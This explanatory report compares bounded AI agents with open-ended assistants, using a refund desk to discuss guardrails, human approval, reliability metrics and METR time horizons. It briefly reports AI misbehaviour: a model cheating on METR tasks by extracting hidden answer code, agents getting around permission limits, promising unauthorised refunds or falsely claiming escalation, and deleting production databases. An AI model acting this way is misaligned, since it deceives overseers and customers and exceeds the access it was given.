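# Bounded AI agents and open-ended generative systems: designs, human checkpoints and evidence on reliability

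## What bounded agents and open-ended systems are

A bounded AI agent is an AI system whose developers restrict in advance one or more of its tasks, information sources, steps and permitted actions. A shop's refund assistant is a typical example. An open-ended generative system, such as the chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude, accepts any request and chooses how to answer it. Developers, buyers and researchers disagree about how much restriction makes these systems dependable.

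### The parts of an agent

Both kinds of system run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes by predicting the next fragment, one at a time. On its own, a language model only produces text, and it can draw only on its training text and the current conversation. It has no information, for example, about an order that a customer placed last month. It usually picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

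A tool is a function that the model can call to reach something outside the conversation. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data, such as a query to a customer database, from tools that act, such as one that sends an email or updates a record. To use a tool, the model writes a request that names the function and its inputs, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. Developers can add ordinary code that checks the request before it is executed, and the model cannot get past that check by persuasion.

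An agent is, roughly, a language model that uses tools over several steps towards a goal. There is no consensus on a more exact definition. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, instead lists features that agents commonly share: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. OpenAI uses a narrower definition, which excludes any application in which the model does not control the course of the work, such as a simple chatbot.

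A knowledge base is a chosen and maintained collection of documents or records that the system should answer from. A shop's might hold its returns policy, help articles and product manuals. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the collection for passages that match the question, then gives the model those passages and the question.

A guardrail is a check or restriction that blocks, changes or redirects a model's inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails are plain rules, such as a list of forbidden terms. Others are language models that judge whether a message is on topic. A human checkpoint is a point at which the system must wait for a person or hand the case over to one. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, distinguishes guardrails, which check automatically, from human review, which pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the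 action.

### Five things that developers can bound

The task is the set of requests the system accepts. OpenAI gives a question about the height of the Empire State Building as an example of a request that a guardrail should flag. The sources are the material the system may answer from, which can be anything from one policy document to the whole web.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes systems mainly by whether developers or the model decides the order of steps. In a fixed workflow, developers write the sequence and the model carries out each step. In a model-directed agent, the model picks the next step or tool and decides when to stop.

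The permitted actions depend on which tools the system has and what each tool allows. A tool that only reads a database gives the system much less access than one that also writes to it. Security engineers call the strict form of this limit least privilege, meaning that a program gets only the access its task requires. Finally, developers choose which decisions stay with a person. IMDA describes a range of human involvement, from approving every action, to approving only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, to only auditing the record afterwards.

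These bounds are independent. For example, a research assistant may choose all its own steps but have no permission to change records, while a fixed six-step workflow may end by paying out money without human review. Calling a product "bounded" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows which of the five its developers restricted, and how tightly.

### One refund request in two systems

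Suppose a customer wants to return headphones 41 days after delivery, but the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. She writes a message explaining that she spent three weeks in hospital, and sends it to both a general chat assistant and the shop's own refund agent.

The general assistant can read her message, whatever she pastes or uploads, and, if it has a search tool, the public web. It cannot read the shop's order records. The model alone decides how to handle the request. It might look up the shop's returns page, or skip the search and state a common return period that is wrong for this shop. It might ask which country she lives in, since consumer law could matter, or draft a polite letter asking for an exception. Without control of a web browser, it can only write, and nothing happens at the shop until she sends the letter. With that control, it could log in to her account and fill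 in the return form, but it would still be acting for her, with only the powers the shop gives any customer.

The refund agent acts for the shop. A guardrail first checks that the message concerns an order, and then the agent looks up the customer. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a study of how such agents follow company policy, the agent finds a customer by name and postcode. It then reads the customer's profile and all four orders, including prices, delivery status and the original payment method, which the general assistant did not have.

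Next the agent needs the refund rule. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of sellers and buyers, includes an instruction that would suit this shop. The agent must use only the policy text provided, must not state any return period or condition that the text lacks, and should deny a refund to a buyer who changes her mind after the period has ended. Under that instruction, the agent should refuse this customer's refund. If the shop wants to allow an exception for a hospital stay, it has to choose who decides, and a cautious shop chooses a supervisor.

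OpenAI's documentation explains the pause with the example of a tool that cancels orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the software holds the call, records an interruption and returns the state of the run, which the shop can store. The supervisor approves or rejects the call, hours later if necessary, and the same run continues from where it stopped.

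If the supervisor agrees, the agent makes the refund. The tool limits what can go wrong. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, gives its retail agent a return tool with three inputs: the order number, the items and the payment method. There is no field for an amount, so the model cannot invent one. If the payment method is not in the customer's profile, the software returns an error. Other rules appear only in the written policy, and the model can break them, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

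The agent's reply to the customer is the hardest thing to bound. In the *LedgerAgent* example, the model offers to refund $989.70 to a Mastercard, although the policy allows refunds only to the gift card that paid for the order or another one in the profile. A policy layer checks the refund before it reaches the database, but by then the customer has already read the offer. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task built around this weakness. The agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but the customer demands far more than the limit. A larger refund needs approval from Finance, and no such approval exists. The agent can fail by promising the refund or by claiming that it has passed the request to Finance. A cap on what the agent can pay prevents neither reply, and a false statement can be a failure by itself. *Reliability Engineering for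 AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, among recent AI failures.

### A difference of degree

The two systems are usually more alike than the refund example suggests, because most bounded products are built around general models. The University of Iowa (2026), in advice to its staff, describes chat interfaces and purpose-built agents as products of similar technology, with the agent also having instructions, selected sources and somebody to update it whenever a policy changes. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, reports that nearly all of them depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that had put agents to work, of which 17 used proprietary frontier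 models and 14 had not adjusted the model's weights at all.

General assistants have become more like agents, and by 2026 they search the web, cite pages, run code and operate browsers. The AI Agent Index, which includes ChatGPT Agent, places browser agents at levels 4 to 5 of its autonomy scale and deployed enterprise agents at levels 3 to 5, so the two groups overlap. IMDA describes most agents inside companies as hybrids of fixed rules and some autonomy. Even the refund desk is hard to place on the scale. Anthropic considers customer support a natural fit for more open-ended agents, and OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a decision that depends too much on context for a conventional rules engine.

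### What reliability means

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues use the definition of reliability from the engineering body IEEE, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Pan, Hong and Xie add that a reliability figure must come with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They count an agent as successful if it detects a gap in its information and hands the case to a person, and as failing if it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning.

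Two agents can have the same average accuracy even if one's errors are much easier to predict. Suppose two refund agents each handle 80% of requests correctly. Agent A always gets eight kinds of request right and two kinds wrong, while Agent B has an 80% chance of getting any request right, whatever its kind. The shop can send A's two bad kinds to a person and get nearly every refund right, but it can't tell which of B's requests need a person.

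Yao and colleagues proposed a measure that distinguishes the two agents. If a task succeeds with probability *p* on each run, then *k* independent runs all succeed with probability *p*^*k*. Their measure, pass^*k*, is the average of *p*^*k* over all tasks. For eight runs, agent A scores 80% and agent B about 17%. On the 2024 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The model was therefore somewhat like agent A, succeeding reliably on some tasks and failing reliably on others, though on many tasks its results varied between runs.

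Consistency over repeated runs is distinct from accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task, and average the result over tasks. The score is 1 when a task always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.36. An agent that failed every time would also get 1, so a high score is good only if accuracy is also high.

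Neither number measures how much harm a failure does. A customer wrongly refused a refund is annoyed but can appeal, while the harm from exposing another customer's data may be irreparable. Rabanser and colleagues therefore calculate safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. In their customer-service tests, the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

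They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that overall reliability had improved only a little while accuracy had risen much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. One explanation they offer is that structured work makes consistent behaviour easier. If so, the result favours bounding, but the evidence is weak because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, the customer-service part was reduced to 26 tasks, and each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

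How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Why comparing two products settles little

Suppose a test finds that the shop's refund agent is right 95% of the time and a general assistant 80%. Several differences between them could explain the gap. The refund agent may run on a newer model, and it can read the order, which the assistant cannot. It has pages of instructions about this shop, its interface asks for the order number at the start, and it may hand the most difficult requests to people before anyone scores them. Some of these differences, such as the newer model, have nothing to do with restriction. To measure the effect of a bound, a tester has to change that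 bound and keep everything else, including the model, the same.

Only 39% of the practitioners whom Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. For example, one agent for personnel work had replaced a mix of human procedure and older software, so there was no single thing to compare it with. Results also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that a reliability claim covers only the exact configuration that produced the evidence, so a change of model, prompt, tool or workflow requires a new test of whatever it affects.

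General benchmarks do not fill the gap. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations and found the tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of employment. A model's average score on such benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a task like a late return.

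People have drawn three views on how to build these systems from evidence of this kind. Some would restrict both the task and the steps the model can take, so that it has few chances to go wrong. Others would trust general models because they think built-in restrictions prevent more useful work than errors. Still others would let the model choose its own steps within limits that software enforces regardless of what the model writes.

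## The case for narrow tasks, fixed sources and frequent human checks

People who favour tight restriction would give an agent one narrow task, a fixed set of sources and few steps, and would require a person to approve any serious action. They argue that a narrow task is easier to test, a fixed path has fewer places to fail, restricted access limits the damage the agent can do, and a named person remains answerable for the result.

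### Why restriction should help

Suppose the refund agent handles only returns under one written policy. The shop can take 300 past requests, work out the right decision for each and run the agent on them. If the agent makes no mistakes, the shop can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would handle 300 cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This works only if the test requests resemble future ones. The shop can more or less arrange that for returns, but it is much harder for a general assistant, whose next request could concern anything.

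Anthropic made the engineering argument in *Building effective agents* (December 2024). It recommended "finding the simplest solution possible, and only increasing complexity when needed", which may mean a single model call with retrieved documents and no agent. If a task divides cleanly into fixed parts, each model call becomes easier, and ordinary code can check the work between calls. An agent that directs itself costs more, and its errors can compound. In one small example, Anthropic reported that its coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths until engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, after which the model used it without error.

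Anthropic advised starting with a restricted system and testing to decide how much of the restriction to keep. It recommended model-directed agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and it accepted added complexity if it demonstrably improved results.

The case for limiting an agent's access holds however well the model reasons. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, cites production agents whose mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes such incidents to the tools the agents had, since a model's bad decision does direct harm only if some tool can carry it out. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions but not necessarily the exposures, because an agent that can read a record can still reveal it to the wrong person.

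The argument about answerability is partly about incentives. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises three years of MIT interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. Armstrong and Shah describe a moral hazard in which a worker uses AI to produce work that looks impressive but contains errors or hides a lack of understanding. They recommend holding the worker accountable for the output, and suggest that employers plant random errors and reward the people who notice them. They add that the worker needs enough expertise to scrutinise the output. At the refund desk, the supervisor's name would go on the hospital exception, and she would have to know the returns policy well enough to overrule the agent. These lessons come from early experiments, and Armstrong and Shah do not measure how much accountability reduces errors.

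### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make the strongest general argument for keeping people in control. They summarise their finding as "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels of agent by what the model controls. The last column applies these levels to the refund desk.

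| Level | What the model controls | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the course of the program | It rewords an email that staff then send |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | It sorts messages into refunds and repairs |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | It looks up one order |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | It investigates a request until it has enough information |
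| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | It writes its own program to change the shop's records |

Mitchell and colleagues object to the last level. At the other four, developers control the code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches that no developer foresaw, and might override the controls meant to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, and say the balance of risk and benefit depends on the task and the kind of human involvement.

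To reach this conclusion, they collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and judged how each changes as autonomy grows. They marked nine values as riskier with more autonomy and five as mixed, because the benefits also grow. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but a shop cannot use that claim to work out how much risk it would add by moving up one level, or whether the extra work done would justify that risk.

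Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for human checks when the checker has a second source of information. A refund supervisor who sees only the agent's summary of a case has nothing to compare it with.

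The paper also defines a fully autonomous agent inconsistently. In the text, such an agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", while in the table of levels it only has to create and run new code. A coding agent confined to an isolated test environment fits the table's definition, but arguably not the text's. Under the table's broader definition, the argument applies to coding agents already in everyday use, and the conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is hard to accept. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a pattern in which the model writes code to call its tools and process the results. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results in this way raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%. Under the text's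 narrower definition, the argument covers only unconfined agents. Few people who run a refund desk want one, and the argument gives them little reason to prefer fixed steps over a confined agent that chooses its own.

### What teams with working agents do

The best evidence on actual practice is *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which Pan and colleagues collected data between April and November 2025. They conducted 20 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes each and received 306 valid survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or in a pilot. The survey figures below cover only those 86 systems, and the number of answers varies by question because every question was optional.

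Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agent could take before it needed input from its user, 68% said at most ten and 47% said at most four. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams used fixed workflows. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered a question on quality, 74% relied on human evaluation and 52% used a second model as a judge, often combining the two. Reliability was a large part of the motive for these choices. When 29 respondents ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, robustness and scalability.

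Teams also restricted who could use their agents. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because mistakes there had less serious consequences and an expert was close by.

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, the most common security design. One of these agents investigates failures in running software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Three other teams let their agents act only in an isolated or simulated environment. For example, an agent that moves old code to a new version works on a mirrored copy, and its changes reach the real code only after they pass software checks.

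One team put a wrapper interface between the agent and its production tools. The agent can call only the functions the team wrote for it, and the interface hides how the underlying systems work. Another team gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, so an employee who cannot open a salary file cannot get the agent to open it. That team reported that the agent could still get around the limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

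The insurance-approval agent, which helps clinicians prepare requests for an insurer's approval, combines several restrictions. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order. The model works by itself within each step but cannot change the order or the objective. A second model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the cases with low scores. They also review a random sample of those with high scores, because the second model can be confidently wrong. Testing was difficult even for this narrow task. No public data existed, so the team spent months collecting and labelling its own, and the consequences of an error appear only later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval.

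### Whether the restrictions caused the success

Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through advances in models or algorithms. Their interviews support this as a description of what teams believe. Teams said they had chosen to give up some capability in exchange for more control. Their judgement deserves weight because they had live users and stood to lose if their systems failed.

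A survey of working agents cannot show that restricting them made them work. Suppose 100 teams each build an agent, 70 with a short step limit and 30 without, and half the agents in each group fail. A survey of the 50 agents that work would find that 70% have a short limit, even though the limit made no difference. To detect an effect, a researcher would need to include the failed agents or run the same agent with different limits.

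In their one comparison, Pan and colleagues add prototypes, research systems and retired systems to the sample, and find that agents in the larger sample take more steps before they need a user. They infer that teams reduce autonomy as a system approaches deployment. This may be right, but they compared different systems and did not follow any prototype as it became a product. Research systems might also attempt longer tasks.

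The wording of the survey questions makes the headline figures weaker evidence of human checks. The survey asked how many steps an agent can take before it requires user input, which is not always a check. A support agent that looks up two records, answers and waits for the customer's next message would count among the 47%, even if nobody reviewed its work. Interviewed teams also capped steps to keep response times down. The question behind the 74% figure counted expert review, crowdsourced ratings and deliberate attempts to break the system, some of which can happen before launch, so the figure does not mean that a person checks each output in 74% of deployed agents.

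Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests (which give different versions to different users), so they could not have measured how much a restriction helped on a fixed set of cases. Narrow tasks may be easier to test, but this argument for them is weakened by the fact that most of these teams had not built a benchmark.

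The cause could also run the other way, with teams restricting agents because they cannot check the agents' work quickly. Only one of the 20 let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks on code. Such checks quickly show whether code compiles and passes its tests, but most of the other agents had no comparably fast signal. If this explanation is correct, restriction is partly a substitute for verification, and teams should loosen restrictions wherever verification improves.

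The samples are also small. Even if the 60 people who answered the question about steps had been a random sample, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and through events and a course connected with Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Pan and colleagues describe their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

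Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. Surge AI, where they work, built a simulated retailer of computer parts and gave models 150 customer-support tasks with no limit on tool calls. GPT-5.2, the best model in December 2025, failed about 40% of them. The researchers take this as a sign that the ten-step limits in production reflect real weaknesses in the models. The failure rate is a good reason not to have left those models unsupervised, but the test had no version with a step limit, so it cannot show that a limit would have helped.

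One failure in the test suggests that giving a model fewer steps sometimes would not prevent errors. GPT-5 had to find support tickets that staff should reclassify as returns. It retrieved a message from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's purchase and mentioned that the package had already arrived. The model had the information it needed but did not recognise the case as a return. Fewer steps would not have corrected that, but a person reading the ticket probably would have. Newer models have also replaced every model in the test.

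### Practice since 2025

Several sources from 2026 suggest that limits on agents have loosened, at least in software development. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take actions, such as editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a whole browser or computer, drove the increase.

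Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages containing the tools, and he notes that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day. Software development accounted for about 90% of the downloads. The figures show that agents can do more, but a tool that can act may still wait for someone's approval, so they are not evidence that people check agents less.

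Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has more direct evidence on checking. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

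Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. If so, these users no longer check frequently but still take responsibility for the agent's work. However, this compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

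Restrictions were still normal for other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement appeared to be less common for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest (87%), which is a problem if the hardest work needs the most checking. Claude classified the calls and could not see any review that happened outside the records. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, where automated tests make looser control easier to justify. The data therefore provide little evidence that companies have loosened control of agents that pay refunds or prepare insurance requests.

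Anthropic's own engineering advice has moved further than this. One of its engineers has worked on getting Claude to build complete applications without human intervention. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the software around a model is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do, which can become outdated as models improve. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could hold, so the engineers added resets.

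That warning applies to some restrictions more than others. If a shop limits its refund agent to ten steps because the model loses track after twelve, it should test the limit again whenever it changes the model. The shop might also cap payments, or name a supervisor who answers for exceptions, because a mistake would be expensive and somebody must be able to put it right. Those reasons still apply with a better model, since it makes fewer mistakes but each one is just as expensive.

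## The case for general models with few built-in restrictions

Some people apply the warning about outdated limits to almost everything developers build around a model. They would give a general model a goal, tools and access to information, and let it decide how to do the work. In their view, hand-built steps are designed around the weaknesses of an old model, hold back a newer one, and fail on requests that nobody foresaw.

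### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that predates today's agents. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go programs made similar progress 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

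Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power will stay constant. On that assumption, adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system, and at first it works. As computation gets cheaper, the hand-built part stops improving and makes the extra computation harder to use. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but says that in practice work on one takes time from the other, and researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have already discovered.

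Sutton was writing about research methods, so applying his lesson to a refund desk requires a further argument. Suppose the shop builds a workflow that looks up the delivery date, compares it with the 30-day limit, and then refunds or refuses. This year's model handles 80% of requests correctly on its own and 90% inside the workflow, which ensures that it checks the date. Next year's model could handle 95% on its own because it also detects when a parcel went to the wrong address. The workflow would hold that model to 90% because it lets the model consider only the date.

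Those numbers are invented, but Ritchie and colleagues observed failures of this kind in a simulated computer-parts shop. One task was to list the customers who had ordered a recalled motherboard. The correct sequence is to find the product's identifier, search the orders for it, and return the names. Two weaker models, Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium, skipped the first step and put the product's name in the identifier field. A developer could fix that error with a three-step workflow. Stronger models had largely mastered such planning and failed mainly at drawing inferences from context, which the workflow would not fix.

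Another task shows how a fixed sequence of steps can fail on a request its designer did not foresee. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for the brand, found nothing, and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. A workflow with one search step would have produced the wrong answer whichever model ran it. A developer could add a second search, but would first have to foresee the difference in spacing. This is good evidence that freedom to change course can help, although Ritchie and colleagues did not run the same model with and without fixed steps.

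Claude scored higher on BrowseComp when it filtered its own tool results, which also fits the argument. However, Anthropic reported this result about its own model, and the task was web research, where a mistake does little harm.

The bitter lesson applies much more to some bounds than to others. It counts against fixed steps, because a more capable model may find a better way to investigate a product return. Such a model may also search a document collection better than a hand-built retrieval system does. But no amount of computation will reveal that a particular shop accepts returns for 30 days rather than 60. The shop chose that number, so someone has to write it down and give it to the model.

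Sutton says that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and a shop may care mostly about the short term. If a shop spends a month building a refund workflow and a new model makes it redundant a year after work began, the shop has still handled refunds better for eleven months.

### What hand-built structure costs to maintain

The economic part of the argument is that someone has to maintain every workflow, document collection and rule. When a shop changes its returns policy, someone has to find each article, prompt and rule that mentions the old one. Structure that worked with an old model can also cause problems with a new one. For example, the shop might have written "check the delivery date" three times in its prompt because an older model kept skipping that step. A newer model that follows instructions more literally might ask the customer to confirm the date three times.

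New models arrive often. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, lists four successive OpenAI models between November 2025 and April 2026 in the update log of its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A shop need not adopt each one, but it has to retest its agent whenever it switches. Suppose the agent has eight hand-built pieces. To learn which still help, the shop must run its 300 test requests once with everything in place and once without each piece, which makes 2,700 runs. The pieces may also interact, and testing all 256 combinations would take 76,800 runs. Few shops would do this much testing, so old fixes are likely to stay in place because nobody knows whether it is safe to remove them.

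This is a good reason to build less, but a general agent also needs upkeep. The shop must already keep its returns policy accurate for its human staff, so giving the text to an agent adds little work. Testing takes more work, though, because an agent that can take many routes needs more tests than one with a fixed route.

Letting a model choose its own steps can also take a lot of computation. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that its researchers' median daily spending on coding agents was $2,400 in October 2026, up from $1,500 a month earlier. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000. Handling a refund would cost far less than a day of AI research, but the shop still has to weigh the larger computing bill against the engineering time saved.

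### The trend behind the argument

How quickly structure becomes obsolete depends on how quickly models improve. The most widely cited measure of that improvement is METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for it. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length in human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It does not mean that the agent can work unattended for that long, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

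Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary on a technology site, puts the horizon of the best models at roughly 4 minutes in early 2024. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a horizon of about 17 hours. On METR's current fit, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is roughly a sevenfold increase per year. If that continues, splitting a seven-hour job into one-hour pieces could become unnecessary within a year, at least for work that resembles METR's tasks.

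METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and only 5 of the 228 take a person that long. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR (2026) also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies more often than any public model it had tested in the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

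In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The trend is therefore better evidence about work that software can check than about judgements such as whether a hospital stay justifies a late refund.

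### Success half the time is not reliability

The main objection to the argument from time horizons is that a shop cannot use an agent that gets half its refunds wrong. METR also publishes a much shorter 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The table gives both horizons for METR's newer set of tasks, using figures Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026.

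| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The choice of success level can change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. However, the uncertainty is large, and the interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes. The 80% figures also depend heavily on the tasks and the fitting method. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon rose from 27 to 49 minutes between the two sets of tasks, while its 50% horizon barely changed.

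Even an 80% success rate is low for a refund desk. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve gives a rough estimate. If the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon, then Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons imply that *b* is about 0.8. The 99% horizon would then be between three and four minutes. A simple refund might take a person about that long, but METR's tasks are so different from refunds that the figure is weak evidence of how a refund agent would perform.

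People who trust the trend can reply that all these horizons lengthen together. METR finds very similar trends at success rates of 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher rates. If horizons double every 129 days, the best models' 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in just under a year, and their 99% horizon would do so in about three years. This assumes that the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape far beyond the success rates METR has measured. If both assumptions hold, restrictions that serve only to improve accuracy will become unnecessary, but years later than the headline figures suggest.

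Retries help less than they seem to, because an agent can fail the same task every time. This weakens another reply, that a failure matters little if someone can detect it and let the agent try again. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt per task and about 66% with five attempts and a perfect checker. Five attempts would give 97% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

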